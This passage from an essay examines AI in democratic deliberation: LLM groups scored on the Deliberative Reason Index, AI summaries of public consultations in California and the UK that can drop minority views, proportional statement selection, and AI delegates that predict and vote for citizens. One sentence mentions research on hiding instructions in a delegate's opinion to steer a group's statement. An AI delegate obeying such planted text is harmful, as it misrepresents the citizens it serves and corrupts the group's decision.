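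An LLM's arguments can still be useful, even if having no stake disqualifies it as a party to the discussion. Members of citizens' assemblies learn from experts who often have no stake either, but who serve as witnesses rather than as parties. A moderator ought to have no stake, so an LLM's lack of one might help suit it to that role, provided that the company behind it has no stake either.

Commitments raise a different difficulty. Suppose an LLM agrees on Tuesday that cost should count for less than disabled access. Engineers could largely ensure consistency by storing that statement and making the model repeat it on Thursday. But people rely on each other's commitments because they expect them to be kept even when that becomes awkward, and because someone who breaks one loses others' trust. Keeping a commitment never becomes awkward for an LLM. And if its developer replaces the model on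 Wednesday, the model that made the commitment to the residents is no longer there to keep it.

An LLM also cannot easily answer for what it says because, as Revel and Pénigaud point out, it faces no consequences. Residents can, and should be able to, complain to the council that installed it or the company that built it, but they are then holding people responsible for a tool. Chwalisz and colleagues draw on the writer Gillian Stamp, who describes accountability as something people *feel* towards those they depend on, such as colleagues whose judgement they need. A neighbour who misled the meeting has to face the other residents when they next meet.

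Defenders of AI participants might answer that these conditions are about standing, and that what matters is whether LLMs can reason together about contested questions. Flechtner (2026) tested this in *The Deliberative Deficit* by having groups of five LLM agents deliberate on twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies, using eleven set-ups of models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each set-up and topic, some groups received a bare instruction to deliberate, some received detailed advice on doing it well, and some answered the study's survey twice without any discussion. The study ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,980 runs.

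The main measure was the Deliberative Reason Index. Members rate a list of statements about the issue and rank several policies. For each pair of members, the index compares the correlation between their ratings with the correlation between their rankings, each of which can run from −1 to 1. If two members' ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.1, the gap is 0.7. They see the problem similarly but prefer different policies, which suggests that at least one of them hasn't thought it through. If both correlations are −0.5, the gap is zero, because the two members disagree roughly as much about policy as about the reasons. Smaller gaps give a higher score, so a group's score can rise even if its members don't reach agreement.

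| | LLM groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain on the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.3 to +0.4 | −1.2 |

The LLMs were about as courteous as people and gave reasons about as readily. With detailed advice, however, they gained less than a third as much on the index as people did, and with the bare instruction they showed no reliable gain. They did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and their scores fell on health reform in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala, where values conflict more. Their views were about a third as diverse as people's at the start and then moved slightly apart, whereas people's views moved closer together.

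The design explains part of this. Most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions and randomness turned off, so they unsurprisingly thought alike. Groups that mixed models from different companies were more diverse, but only about half as diverse as people. In a small follow-up of sixty runs, Flechtner gave the agents contrasting viewpoints taken from real assembly members. These agents started further apart than people do, but their index scores still didn't improve. Their views of the reasons moved closer together, while their policy rankings didn't change. Human members of the same assemblies had moved more on the policies.

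The study tested LLMs talking to each other, so a single LLM among four residents might behave differently, and newer models might do better. Flechtner treats the index as a minimum requirement, so passing it would not show that a model deliberates. The study also found that courteous, well-argued talk can go with little progress in reasoning, which could happen among people too. Li and colleagues scored their groups on an earlier measure related to the one on which the LLMs nearly equalled humans, so their chatbot may have improved how people talked more than how well they thought together.

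Flechtner concludes that LLMs can serve as tools, for example by translating, prompting reflection or flagging rule violations, as long as people keep the authority to decide what counts as a good reason. The warning sign that they are losing this authority is that they start trying to persuade the machine. Alex could raise a neglected argument without encouraging people to do this, by presenting it as something people elsewhere have said and asking whether anyone in the room wants to defend it.

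## AI summaries of mass public consultations

When a government asks the public to comment on a plan, people write to officials instead of to one another. A popular consultation can attract more than 100,000 responses, which officials have long handled by skimming, sampling or paying contractors. Many now use an LLM for part of the reading, so the person making the decision may see only the theme assigned to a resident's response and not the argument in it.

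The OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, studied 50 uses of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries. The foundation's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) lists "sense-making" (finding patterns in what people write) among the most widespread of nine uses, along with translation and chatbots that answer questions. In Cambridge in the UK, one such tool roughly halved the time officials needed to analyse a consultation in 2024. Such cases show that officials find the software useful, but it is harder to learn what the software left out, because officials usually turn to it when nobody has time to read every response.

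### Rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires

In January 2025 the Palisades and Eaton fires devastated parts of Los Angeles. The next month California launched an online programme, Engaged California, and made the recovery its first subject. Between March and mid-May, people affected by the fires rated the importance of ten topics and wrote 1,289 comments. Staff gave the comments to Anthropic's LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to look for recurring themes. An LLM's answer can change with the wording of the request, so they tried several wordings. Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA* explains that they concentrated on the answers that came up often under all of them.

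This is a sensible precaution against trusting a single output, but it favours common views. A concern that only a few people raised is the most likely to appear under one wording but not another. The state did print some disagreements in full, such as those over whether rebuilt homes should have natural gas and whether the area was too dangerous for more housing.

A group of policy experts, disaster specialists and community leaders then used generative AI to turn the comments into 19 policy options, which residents discussed and voted on. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports 3,977 votes. That is an average of about 209 per option, in a programme that had invited more than 3,000 people. The five options with the broadest support became an action plan to bury power lines, improve the water supply for firefighting, strengthen emergency communications, help people find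 financial aid, and provide staff to guide them through building permits. Average support ranged from 82% to 92%.

The summarising therefore produced the ballot as well as informing officials. Residents could oppose an option but couldn't vote for one that the drafting had left out, as in the Habermas Machine's elections over statements.

The state shares the results with utilities and with county, city and federal agencies. In the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, the programme's director called the results a "road map". The state also published a list of what governments were doing about each priority. Los Angeles County, for instance, planned to change its fire code to let people rebuild while the water system was still being upgraded. After renters asked officials not to forget them, the state pointed to rental assistance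 in a county recovery fund.

But some of the listed actions came too early to be responses. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the order to speed up burying power lines in March 2025, months before residents finished choosing it as a priority. Newsom may well have been right not to wait, but authorisation depends partly on what officials would have done if residents had wanted something else, and a list of things governments were already doing can't show that.

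The second round asked state employees how to make government more efficient, and 1,469 of them left 2,477 comments. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes the analysis. The team planned to have an LLM extract every proposed solution and then count which ones came up most. That failed because employees wrote long comments that mixed several ideas with background, feelings and acronyms. The team gave up on ranking, and researchers instead sorted a random sample by hand, developed a scheme that eventually had 10 themes and 65 subthemes, and had the LLM label the rest. When the LLM couldn't place a comment, it sometimes attached all 65 subthemes, so the comment added to every total but its labels didn't show what the employee wanted. Staff improved the definitions and labelled the last odd cases themselves.

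The third round, on AI and work, was open to every Californian from May to July 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes drew the strongest support: making AI companies answer for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state says the recommendations will help guide its policy, but the themes are so general that it is hard to think of a policy they would rule out. One participant had made a more specific suggestion that a legislature could vote on, which was to test models for bias before release.

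### How closely Consult agrees with people

The British government has published detailed tests of Consult, a similar tool built by its Incubator for AI. Consult handles one consultation question at a time, proposing a long list of themes from all the responses and then condensing it. Officials can then merge, split, rename or add themes. An LLM marks the themes that each response mentions, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

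To measure agreement, the unit uses the F1 score, which counts the ticks that the tool and a human reviewer share, the tool's extra ticks and the ticks it missed:

F1 = 2 × shared / (2 × shared + extra + missed)

If Consult ticks "cost" and "safety" and the reviewer ticks "cost", "safety" and "noise", the score is 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1. The evaluators average the scores over all responses.

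Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) was a larger test, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on health and disability benefits.

| | Cosmetic procedures | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| F1, Consult and a reviewer | 0.76 | 0.82 |
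| Responses where the reviewer changed nothing | 60% | 73% |
| F1, two reviewers | 0.81 (from an earlier consultation) | 0.71 |
| Responses with a point outside the list, according to reviewers | 14% | 4.5% |
| Median time to check a response | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |

In the benefits test, reviewers saw Consult's ticks and changed the ones they disagreed with. Consult agreed with the reviewers better than they agreed with each other, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. When two people separately correct the same draft, each version often stays closer to the draft than to the other version. Still, Consult probably made few glaring mistakes, or at least few that people notice in 19 seconds. If it had made many, both reviewers would have fixed the same ones and ended up closer to each other than to Consult.

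The Scottish test shows more clearly how a summary can lose people's views. Consult labelled 47 responses "Other", while reviewers gave that label to nearly 800. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or recorded general disapproval, but others marked points missing from the list of themes. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also deleted "No reason given", disagreeing with the software's judgment that the person had given no clear reason. Reviewers later concluded that Consult had included most of the missing themes in its long list but dropped them when it shortened the list.

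In the benefits consultation, where officials had worked through the long list, the share of responses that made a point not on the list fell to 4.5%. The evaluators reasonably took this as a sign that they had not missed any common theme, though 4.5% is still about 3,200 responses.

Those evaluators also checked for bias and found that Consult performed equally well for people who reported a disability and people who didn't. That is the right check for a consultation on disability benefits, but it can't reveal political slant. To test for that, researchers could take a set of comments on a benefit cut, swap the number for and against, and see whether the summary changes to match. A tool that reports 60% opposition as "strong opposition" but 60% support as "mixed views" is slanted, even if every sentence it writes is defensible. This test matters more for written summaries than for counts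 of themes, because summaries leave more room for emphasis.

Micah Weinberg makes a broader criticism in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, which is a partner in Engaged California. Weinberg argues that AI summaries tend to lose uncommon views, overstate agreement, and favour the framing of people who write in the majority's language. The article illustrates these faults with hypothetical cases, not measurements. The Scottish results partly support the claim that summaries lose uncommon views.

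### Two hundred comments in ten thousand

In one of Weinberg's cases, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan, and 200 of them describe how it would affect one immigrant neighbourhood. Suppose all 200 say that construction would close the street market where many local families work.

If the city reports every theme that at least 5% of people mention, a theme needs 500 of the 10,000 comments to appear. Only 200 comments, or 2%, mention the market, so the city would leave it out. An analyst might instead group those 200 with 1,500 comments about dust and noise under "community impact." The total of 1,700 would be accurate, but planners couldn't tell from it that there was a market.

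A high F1 score wouldn't rule this out. If each comment has one theme, and the tool labels 9,800 comments correctly but files all 200 about the market under the wrong heading, the average score is (9,800 × 1 + 200 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.98, far above what two human reviewers achieve. The benefits evaluation could also have missed errors like this. It found that the order of the themes hardly changed when people corrected the labels, but it left out themes below 5%. This was reasonable, since a few comments more or less can move a rare theme many places, but it means the finding covers only common themes.

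An official might learn more by reading far fewer comments, chosen at random. In a sample of 500, roughly ten would be about the market, and the chance of finding none is about 0.98 to the power of 500, or less than one in 20,000. Reading 500 comments at a minute each takes a little over eight hours. Any city that uses an LLM to analyse all 10,000 could also afford to have a planner do this.

Some cut-off is hard to avoid, because a report that listed every point would be nearly as long as the comments. But a percentage is a poor way to choose which points to include, because it gives 200 people who would lose their livelihoods the same weight as 200 who dislike the colour of the trams.

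### Being heard when nothing changes

Suppose the city would have built the same line on the same timetable even if its planners had read all 200 comments. Have the market traders lost anything?

Someone who cares only about outcomes will say no. Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants to run consultations, comes close to this view in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026). "The purpose of participation is not participation itself," she writes. She says its democratic value lies in the knowledge, experience and judgement that people bring to decisions that matter. On this account, if the traders' knowledge would have changed nothing, it is hard to see what was lost without it.

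One reply the traders can make is that the city treated them unequally. It invited everyone to comment on the same terms, but its planners weighed the reasons of commuters and cyclists and never came across the traders' reasons, so they couldn't have judged them weaker. That is unequal treatment even though nobody is entitled to have a comment adopted. When the traders look for their market in the published report, they can also see that they counted for less than others. Christiano worries about this kind of visible inequality.

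Authorisation gives them another. People hold officials to account partly by asking how they answered an objection. If a planner considered the market and decided against it, the planner can explain why and the traders can attack the explanation in public, but neither is possible if the planner never heard of the market.

Instrumentalists can explain much of this in their own terms. Officials who habitually overlook small groups will eventually overlook something important, so we have reason to condemn the habit even when it does no harm. To see whether anything else is at stake, we can imagine a case without that risk. Suppose that before the consultation opened, the planners had visited the market, understood what it meant to the families there, and decided to go ahead. They would then have learned nothing new from the lost comments.

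The traders' complaint seems much weaker in this version, perhaps because someone had already considered their reasons. This suggests that people have a claim to have their reasons considered, rather than to have an official read every submission. If 3,000 commuters send the same complaint about fares, an official who reads ten of them and takes the point seriously has hardly wronged the other 2,990.

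The hard case is when nobody considered a reason that would have made no difference to the decision. Most people would say that a judge who convicts a defendant without reading the defence has wronged that defendant, even if the defence was hopeless. An instrumentalist can answer that requiring judges to read the defence leads to better verdicts overall. That is true, but the benefit goes to other defendants, and this one seems to have a complaint of their own. A consultation has lower stakes than a trial and promises less, so the wrong to the traders is smaller. It justifies spending some money to avoid losing people's reasons, but probably not cancelling a tram line.

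Feeling heard is different from being heard. "When people feel genuinely heard, they invest in the process," according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). This is a claim about the results of feeling heard, and a city could get the same results by having an LLM send each trader a warm, detailed reply, even if nobody with power over the tram line learned what the traders had said. For the same reason, the traders haven't been heard just because an LLM has processed their comments. An LLM can pass their reasons on to the planners, as an interpreter does, but it can't consider those reasons on the planners' behalf.

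### A list with room for fifty

Generative Social Choice, the method that Sara Fish and colleagues developed, offers a more principled way to decide which views a short report should include. If a list of *k* statements represents 10,000 people, each statement should stand for 10,000/*k* of them, so a like-minded group of that size has a proportional claim to one statement. The group needs 2,000 members if the list has 5 statements and 500 if it has 20, which happens to match the 5% threshold. The 200 people who wrote about the market would need a list of at least 50 statements.

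In outline, to produce a list of 50 statements for 10,000 people, the LLM searches for a statement that some group of 200 would rate as highly as possible. The software assigns that statement to the 200 people who like it most, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the remaining 9,800. After 50 rounds, everyone has a statement.

The proportional method protects small groups by setting people aside once they are represented. If the city printed the 50 most common themes instead, 6,000 commuters who each mentioned several points about fares, seats and timetables could fill the whole list. Under the proportional method, the commuters get about 30 statements and are then set aside. Engaged California's action plan didn't protect small groups in this way, because it took the options with the highest average support. If a fifth of the residents had agreed on a priority that the rest disliked,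 they would not have been entitled to one of the five places.

Fifty statements may sound like too many for a busy official, but California's analysis of its employees' comments had 65 subthemes.

The guarantee that no such group will be ignored is weaker than it first appears. Under the formal definition, the traders count as ignored only if every one of them receives a statement they like less than one they could all have shared, so the condition is met if even one trader receives a good enough statement. The traders also have to agree. If 100 want the city to move the market and 100 want it to reroute the line, neither half is guaranteed a statement on a list of 50. The guarantee covers them only if both halves can support a statement that mentions the market and leaves the remedy open.

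The method also requires knowing how much each person would like each statement. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), Davide Grossi, a computer scientist at the University of Groningen, treats this as a fundamental difficulty for large deliberations. Grossi describes a table with a row for every participant and a column for every idea, in which most cells are empty. If 10,000 people propose 3,000 ideas and each person rates 50 of them, the table has 30 million cells and the participants fill in 500,000, or fewer than 2%. Software has to estimate the rest. Generative Social Choice does this with an LLM, whose predictions are likely to be least accurate for people with unusual views.

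The main evidence that the predictions work is the 84% endorsement rate in the abortion trial, which is high for such a divisive subject. But at the same rate, 1,600 out of 10,000 people would be less well served, and an average doesn't show whether they are scattered or concentrated in a few groups. The predictions may also be less accurate for a consultation about one street market, because an LLM will have been trained on much less text about it than about abortion.

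Counting people also doesn't measure how much the plan would affect each of them. If only 40 people worked at the market, the list would need 250 statements to guarantee them a place, even though the plan might hurt them more than anybody else. And anyone who could submit 200 fake comments could get a place on the list of 50. A city that used the method would still have to identify who the plan affects most and ask them directly.

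### Should machines meet a higher standard than civil servants?

The benefits consultation supports Lazar and Manuali's point that civil servants' own analysis is imperfect. Two reviewers who started from the same suggested labels ended up with identical labels for only 65% of responses.

Weinberg proposes that governments use a tool only if independent tests show that it preserves dissenting and uncommon points about as well as people working without AI do. Noveck wants AI-assisted listening to meet a higher standard, which few traditional consultations would fully meet. The result should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, be traceable to the evidence, let people contest how it represents them, and connect to a real decision.

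One argument for holding machines to a higher standard than human clerks is that their mistakes repeat. Clerks with different habits overlook different things. But if a government uses one model for hundreds of consultations, and the model tends to miss points made indirectly or in broken English, people who write that way lose out every time. A difference too small to matter in any one consultation could then become a lasting inequality.

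*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a British government page, puts spending on this work at about £20 million a year for around 500 consultations, or an average of £40,000 each. Initial tests suggested that Consult would be 400 times cheaper, which would reduce the average to £100. If a department kept a tenth of the old budget for checking the results, it would have £4,000 per consultation, so a lack of money would be a weak reason not to look for missing views.

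Members of the public seem open to the tool on roughly these terms. The *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, by the British innovation charity Nesta, describes 144 people who learned how Consult works and discussed its risks. Of these, 67% agreed that it would benefit consultations, though some said the existing checks weren't good enough.

Holding AI tools to the same standard as human readers seems right for accuracy, since a tool that is as accurate as people and much faster will leave fewer comments unread. The standard for openness should be higher, because software can easily record every label it assigns, while nobody can reconstruct what a clerk was thinking years ago.

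### Tracing and contesting a summary

California has already taken some useful steps. Anyone can download all the fire comments, and Engaged California's *Agenda setting for LA wildfires recovery* displays each one as a dot, coloured by the theme AI assigned it. For the second round, the Office of Data and Innovation saved its prompts and recorded which model versions it used, so that auditors can examine them later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that decision-makers could trace the recommendations from that round to specific comments.

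These links mostly run from the summary to the comments, so an official can check that the LLM didn't invent a theme. A trader whose comment has disappeared needs a link in the other direction, from the comment to what the city did with it. The coloured dots partly provide this, because a resident can find their own comment and see how the software grouped it. They don't show whether the comment influenced the 19 options, which people drew up later with more help from AI.

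Weinberg suggests showing participants how the software categorised their input and letting them flag mistakes. For the transit plan, the city could send all 10,000 people a link to their own comment, its labels and the passage of the draft report that covers it. They might have two weeks to object, and their objections would go to someone authorised to change the report. If 5% objected, that person would have 500 comments to reread, which would take about a day at a minute each. The city could then publish how many objections it received on each theme and what it changed. If 150 of the 200 people who wrote about the market objected to the label "community impact", the pattern would be easy to see.

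Confident, fluent people would probably object more often, so a procedure that relied only on complaints would bring back some of the inequality it was meant to reduce. The random sample of 500 comments would help because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that their view is missing from the summary.

Challenges to a summary also have to come before the decision, because correcting the report after the contracts are signed only improves the record.

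In September 2026 Newsom signed a bill that gives Engaged California a legal basis from January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026), outside organisations that fund the programme may not help choose its topics or join the deliberations. The Office of Data and Innovation must report every year on what participants recommended, whether agencies carried out earlier recommendations, and whether doing so helped. These reports would expose a government that asked for advice and ignored it. But the reporting starts with the recommendations, and the law has no rule on how accurately a summary must reflect the comments and gives participants no right to challenge one. The office must also set standards for using the platform, so it could add both protections without new legislation.

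## AI delegates that deliberate or vote for citizens

An LLM can't summarise the views of residents who never answer a consultation, but an AI delegate could represent them. An AI delegate is a system that speaks, negotiates or votes for a particular citizen by predicting that citizen's views. A hospital cleaner could then have a say in a decision about the night bus while working the night shift. Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and colleagues have built a public website where people's delegates deliberate for them, and *Habermolt* describes how it works and what happened when people used it.

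### How Habermolt works

Each user's delegate runs on an LLM. It first interviews the user and saves what it judges important in a text file called its memory. The user sets how often it looks for new deliberations. Each time, it checks the open topics and joins those where its memory seems to contain enough to represent the user. It writes a short opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements that other delegates have proposed as the group's position. If an important view seems to be missing, it can add a statement. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, determines the winner. Users can instead send their delegate to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

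The delegates deliberate only in a limited sense, since they can read one another's opinions but don't question or answer one another. The website recomputes the winner whenever something changes, rather than in rounds. If a delegate adds a fifth statement to a list of four, the software ranks it third for everyone else until their delegates reconsider.

After the interview, users mainly check whether their delegate represents them accurately. They can edit its memory, opinions, rankings and statements, or withdraw an opinion. A weekly email shows them the recent action that another LLM rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

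By May 2026, 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations, or about 15 each. Their opinions were rather similar. Low and colleagues converted each opinion into numbers representing its meaning and compared opinions within a deliberation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that delegates wrote from memory and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Delegates with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that the LLM filled gaps in the memories with its own habitual responses. The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, though, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views anyway.

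Users also rarely corrected their delegates. Of the 91 people whose delegates the website hosted, only 8 ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their delegates' opinions or may never have checked them.

Low and colleagues had two LLM judges, rather than the users, compare the winning statements with those from nine other methods. The judges rated the winners as the most representative, but gave them only 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single LLM that simply read the opinions and was told to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9 for this. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly practical. But the judges disagree on this, since one rated the specific statements almost as representative as the winners.

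### Predicting a person's choices

An AI delegate can represent a citizen only as well as it can predict that citizen's choices. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested such predictions on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six LLMs on half of the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. The best four were right between 69% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

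A harder baseline is the "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The LLMs beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers had chosen one of Lula's policies, the rule predicted this 71% of the time, and every LLM did so at least 80% of the time. The LLMs also did better than chance when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

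But these predictions used only facts such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Two left-wing men of 26 with master's degrees in Rio would have got the same delegate. Even the best model would have chosen wrongly for its citizen about 23% of the time. The method worked better for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were, and adding the LLM's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. That is a good result for a cheap opinion poll, but it doesn't show that the software could represent any particular person.

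In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained delegates on individuals' own words, using records from 2,290 British participants in an earlier version of the Habermas Machine. They had LLMs write the critiques that participants would have written of a draft statement. One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model, which hadn't seen this critique, also accepted the tax but warned that it shouldn't be severe enough to make people leave.

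Jarrett and colleagues argue that a delegate represents someone well if the group reaches an outcome its members would judge to be as good as the one they would have reached with that person present. The delegate needn't use the same words as the person. Their trained delegates did well by this test. Replacing one person's critique, or everybody's, with a delegate's barely lowered the group's predicted approval of the final statement, although software also made that prediction.

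A flaw in this definition is that a delegate can satisfy it by having little effect on the outcome. In a national referendum, a delegate that voted at random would almost never change the result, so it would count as an excellent representative of anybody. The test can still detect some poor delegates, since LLMs without the special training clearly lowered the predicted approval even when they replaced only one critique. But when another LLM compared the final statements, a single replacement made little difference whichever model wrote it, probably because the mediator tends to ignore unusual critiques. Jarrett and colleagues present their delegates as a way to simulate and improve decision procedures, and don't advocate using them in place of people who can answer for a decision.

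Predictions have improved since the Brazilian study. Revel and Pénigaud cite work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, whose LLMs read the transcript of a long interview with a person and predicted that person's answers with 85% accuracy. This accuracy is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later, so even a perfect score would leave some mismatches. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) extends the Brazilian work to Swiss politics, building delegates for individual lawmakers from their speeches and votes and combining them into models of whole parties. Gudiño-Rosero has also studied attacks in which someone hides instructions in an opinion to steer the group's statement, which is a danger for any system where delegates read each other's text.

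### Why anyone would want one

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that reads each bill and votes as that citizen would. Direct democracy has always been impractical in a large country because citizens would have to read too much. Someone who spent half an hour on each of 300 bills a year would need 150 hours, nearly four working weeks. People therefore elect representatives, but Lazar and Manuali grant that politicians often represent their voters poorly.

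Part of the reason is that voters must choose between whole programmes. Suppose five residents agree with party X or party Y on three issues as follows, and each votes for the party they agree with on more issues.

| Resident | Night bus | School | Park | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |

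In an election with five voters, candidate X can win by three votes to two even though a three-to-two majority prefers candidate Y's policy on each issue. If an AI delegate accurately represented each voter and voted issue by issue, the majority would get the policy it wants each time. But the delegates could also vote for both lower taxes and higher spending, which is one reason to have somebody responsible for the whole programme.

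The case for AI delegates is strongest for people who have hardly any voice now. A night-shift worker, or a carer who can't leave the house, can seldom attend a hearing, while companies send paid staff. Without a delegate, such workers and carers would often go unheard. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that AI systems could represent people in lawmaking that affects them when they lack the capacity to take part themselves. Laws might then be based more on people's actual interests and less on representatives' guesses about them.

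### Can anyone take part by proxy?

Lazar and Manuali think something would be missing even if the cleaner's delegate always argued and voted exactly as the cleaner would have. Their reason is that nobody develops civic virtue by handing politics to an AI system, much as nobody gets fit by sending a friend to the gym.

Defenders of AI delegates can answer that ordinary representation has the same defect, since most citizens don't write laws under that system either. But voters who leave lawmaking to a politician still choose the politician, argue about the choice with other people, and decide whether to keep them. An AI delegate could do all of that too, leaving the citizen only the initial interview with the delegate.

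How much is lost when a citizen sends an AI delegate to a meeting depends on what that person would otherwise have done. A cleaner who would have been at work would have missed the meeting anyway. A retired teacher who used to go to every meeting and now stays at home gives up something valuable. The people who still go also lose out to some extent, because they have fewer neighbours to argue with. A council that introduced delegates to help people like the cleaner would have to monitor whether people like the teacher stopped attending.

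*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 746 Americans helped to divide a budget for AI safety. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when they briefed an AI delegate to join it for them, and 6.1 when they told a single AI system their views and let it decide. They rated the first two methods about equally fair. One person who had a delegate reported feeling "no agency in the discussion", while another who took part directly found it hard to keep up with the bots. All the other members of these discussions were AI systems playing invented people, so the 7.6 doesn't measure how much people like talking to fellow citizens. Participants split evenly when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans.

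Delegates could ask for approval before every vote, but then they would save less time. A user who spent ten minutes checking each of 15 opinions would need two and a half hours, and one who approved all 15 without checking them would exercise little civic virtue. A better delegate would handle most topics and pick out two or three for the user to take up personally. That would be closer to the approach preferred by Enríquez and colleagues, who favor AI that makes it easier for people to deliberate rather than schemes that restructure representation by delegating votes.

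### Is it enough to consent once?

An AI delegate needs the citizen's authority as well as a correct prediction of what the citizen would choose. If your brother correctly predicts that you would sell your car for £3,000, he still has no right to sell it without your permission. People can give such authority in advance and in general terms, as they do when they sign a power of attorney. But authorisation includes holding the delegate to account, so the citizen must also be able to find out what it did, object, and dismiss it.

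Habermolt offers its users all of this, but few use it. Most voters don't read their representative's voting record either, but they benefit from the scrutiny of thousands of other constituents, and of journalists and rivals who are looking for mistakes. Only the owner can check a personal delegate, because other people who see its published opinion can't tell whether it misrepresents what the cleaner said in a private interview. Reporting back helps only if somebody reads the reports. Even then, correcting a Habermolt delegate's memory doesn't correct the opinions it has already given elsewhere.

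A perfect delegate passes one test of control, because it would have voted differently if the cleaner had wanted something different. But on Pettit's view of freedom, it also matters who could change how the delegate votes. If the company that runs the delegate could quietly alter it, the cleaner would get the right votes only because the company chose not to interfere. The company would have that power even if the delegate predicted the cleaner's wishes perfectly. Party leaders can also put pressure on an elected representative, but the representative is a person who can complain about it.

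### One AI politician for everybody

The whole electorate would be watching an AI system that stood for office. People have already put forward a few. In 2018 an "AI mayor" ran in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, with its developer, Michihito Matsuda, as its human proxy. According to The Loop's *Chatbot politicians*, Matsuda promised that it would analyse residents' opinions objectively and make policies to benefit the majority. The claim to objectivity is weak, since somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit and which residents' benefits come first. In Denmark, an artists' collective created a chatbot called Leader Lars to head the Synthetic Party, which registered in 2022.

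Voters seem to like the idea of AI politicians more than actual AI candidates. In *The Perfect Politician* (2024), Ted Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Gudiño and colleagues report that Tama's AI mayoral candidate received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 when it ran again in 2022.

Lechterman argues that such candidates would do only part of a politician's job. Politicians answer questions and vote, but they also negotiate, manage staff, sit on committees and meet the people a law would affect. Better AI systems could do more of this, so the objection may weaken with time. He objects to personal delegates for a different reason. Using them treats politicians as a mechanism for processing preferences, but a good politician also uses judgement and works out compromises, and voters' preferences may be confused or hateful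 until the voters have had to defend them in public.

Lechterman also considers the objection that people governed by a very wise AI system would be alienated from its laws, because the laws didn't come from their own agency. This is close to Lovett and Zuehl's objection to the deity's algorithm. Lechterman is unsure how much it counts against a large reduction in injustice. Laws made by personal delegates would be less alien than an AI ruler's laws, because they would reflect what citizens think, but citizens would mostly learn about them afterwards. In a later article, *Could AI replace politicians?*, Lechterman favours AI that supports human decision-makers over AI that replaces them.

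### Does everyone get an equally good delegate?

The Brazilian delegates would have served some citizens better than others. All six LLMs predicted left-wing volunteers' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices more accurately than non-graduates'. Perfect prediction would remove this inequality, but it would not make delegates equally persuasive, because a delegate can know exactly what a citizen wants and still fail to persuade others.

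Anthis and colleagues simulated 5,947 deliberations, in each of which five delegates for invented citizens divided a budget among four priorities. A delegate had more influence if its instructions told it to write at length, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Delegates also did better if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, while those that ran on Mistral Large did worst. Someone who knew what made delegates influential, or could pay for a better model, would get more of what they wanted even if every citizen had an equal vote.

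Influence is unequal in ordinary politics too, and AI delegates might reduce that inequality by speaking up for people who are shy. But personal delegates would compete against each other. Lechterman points out that voters in a district, by contrast, share one representative, who in principle has to compete for all their votes.

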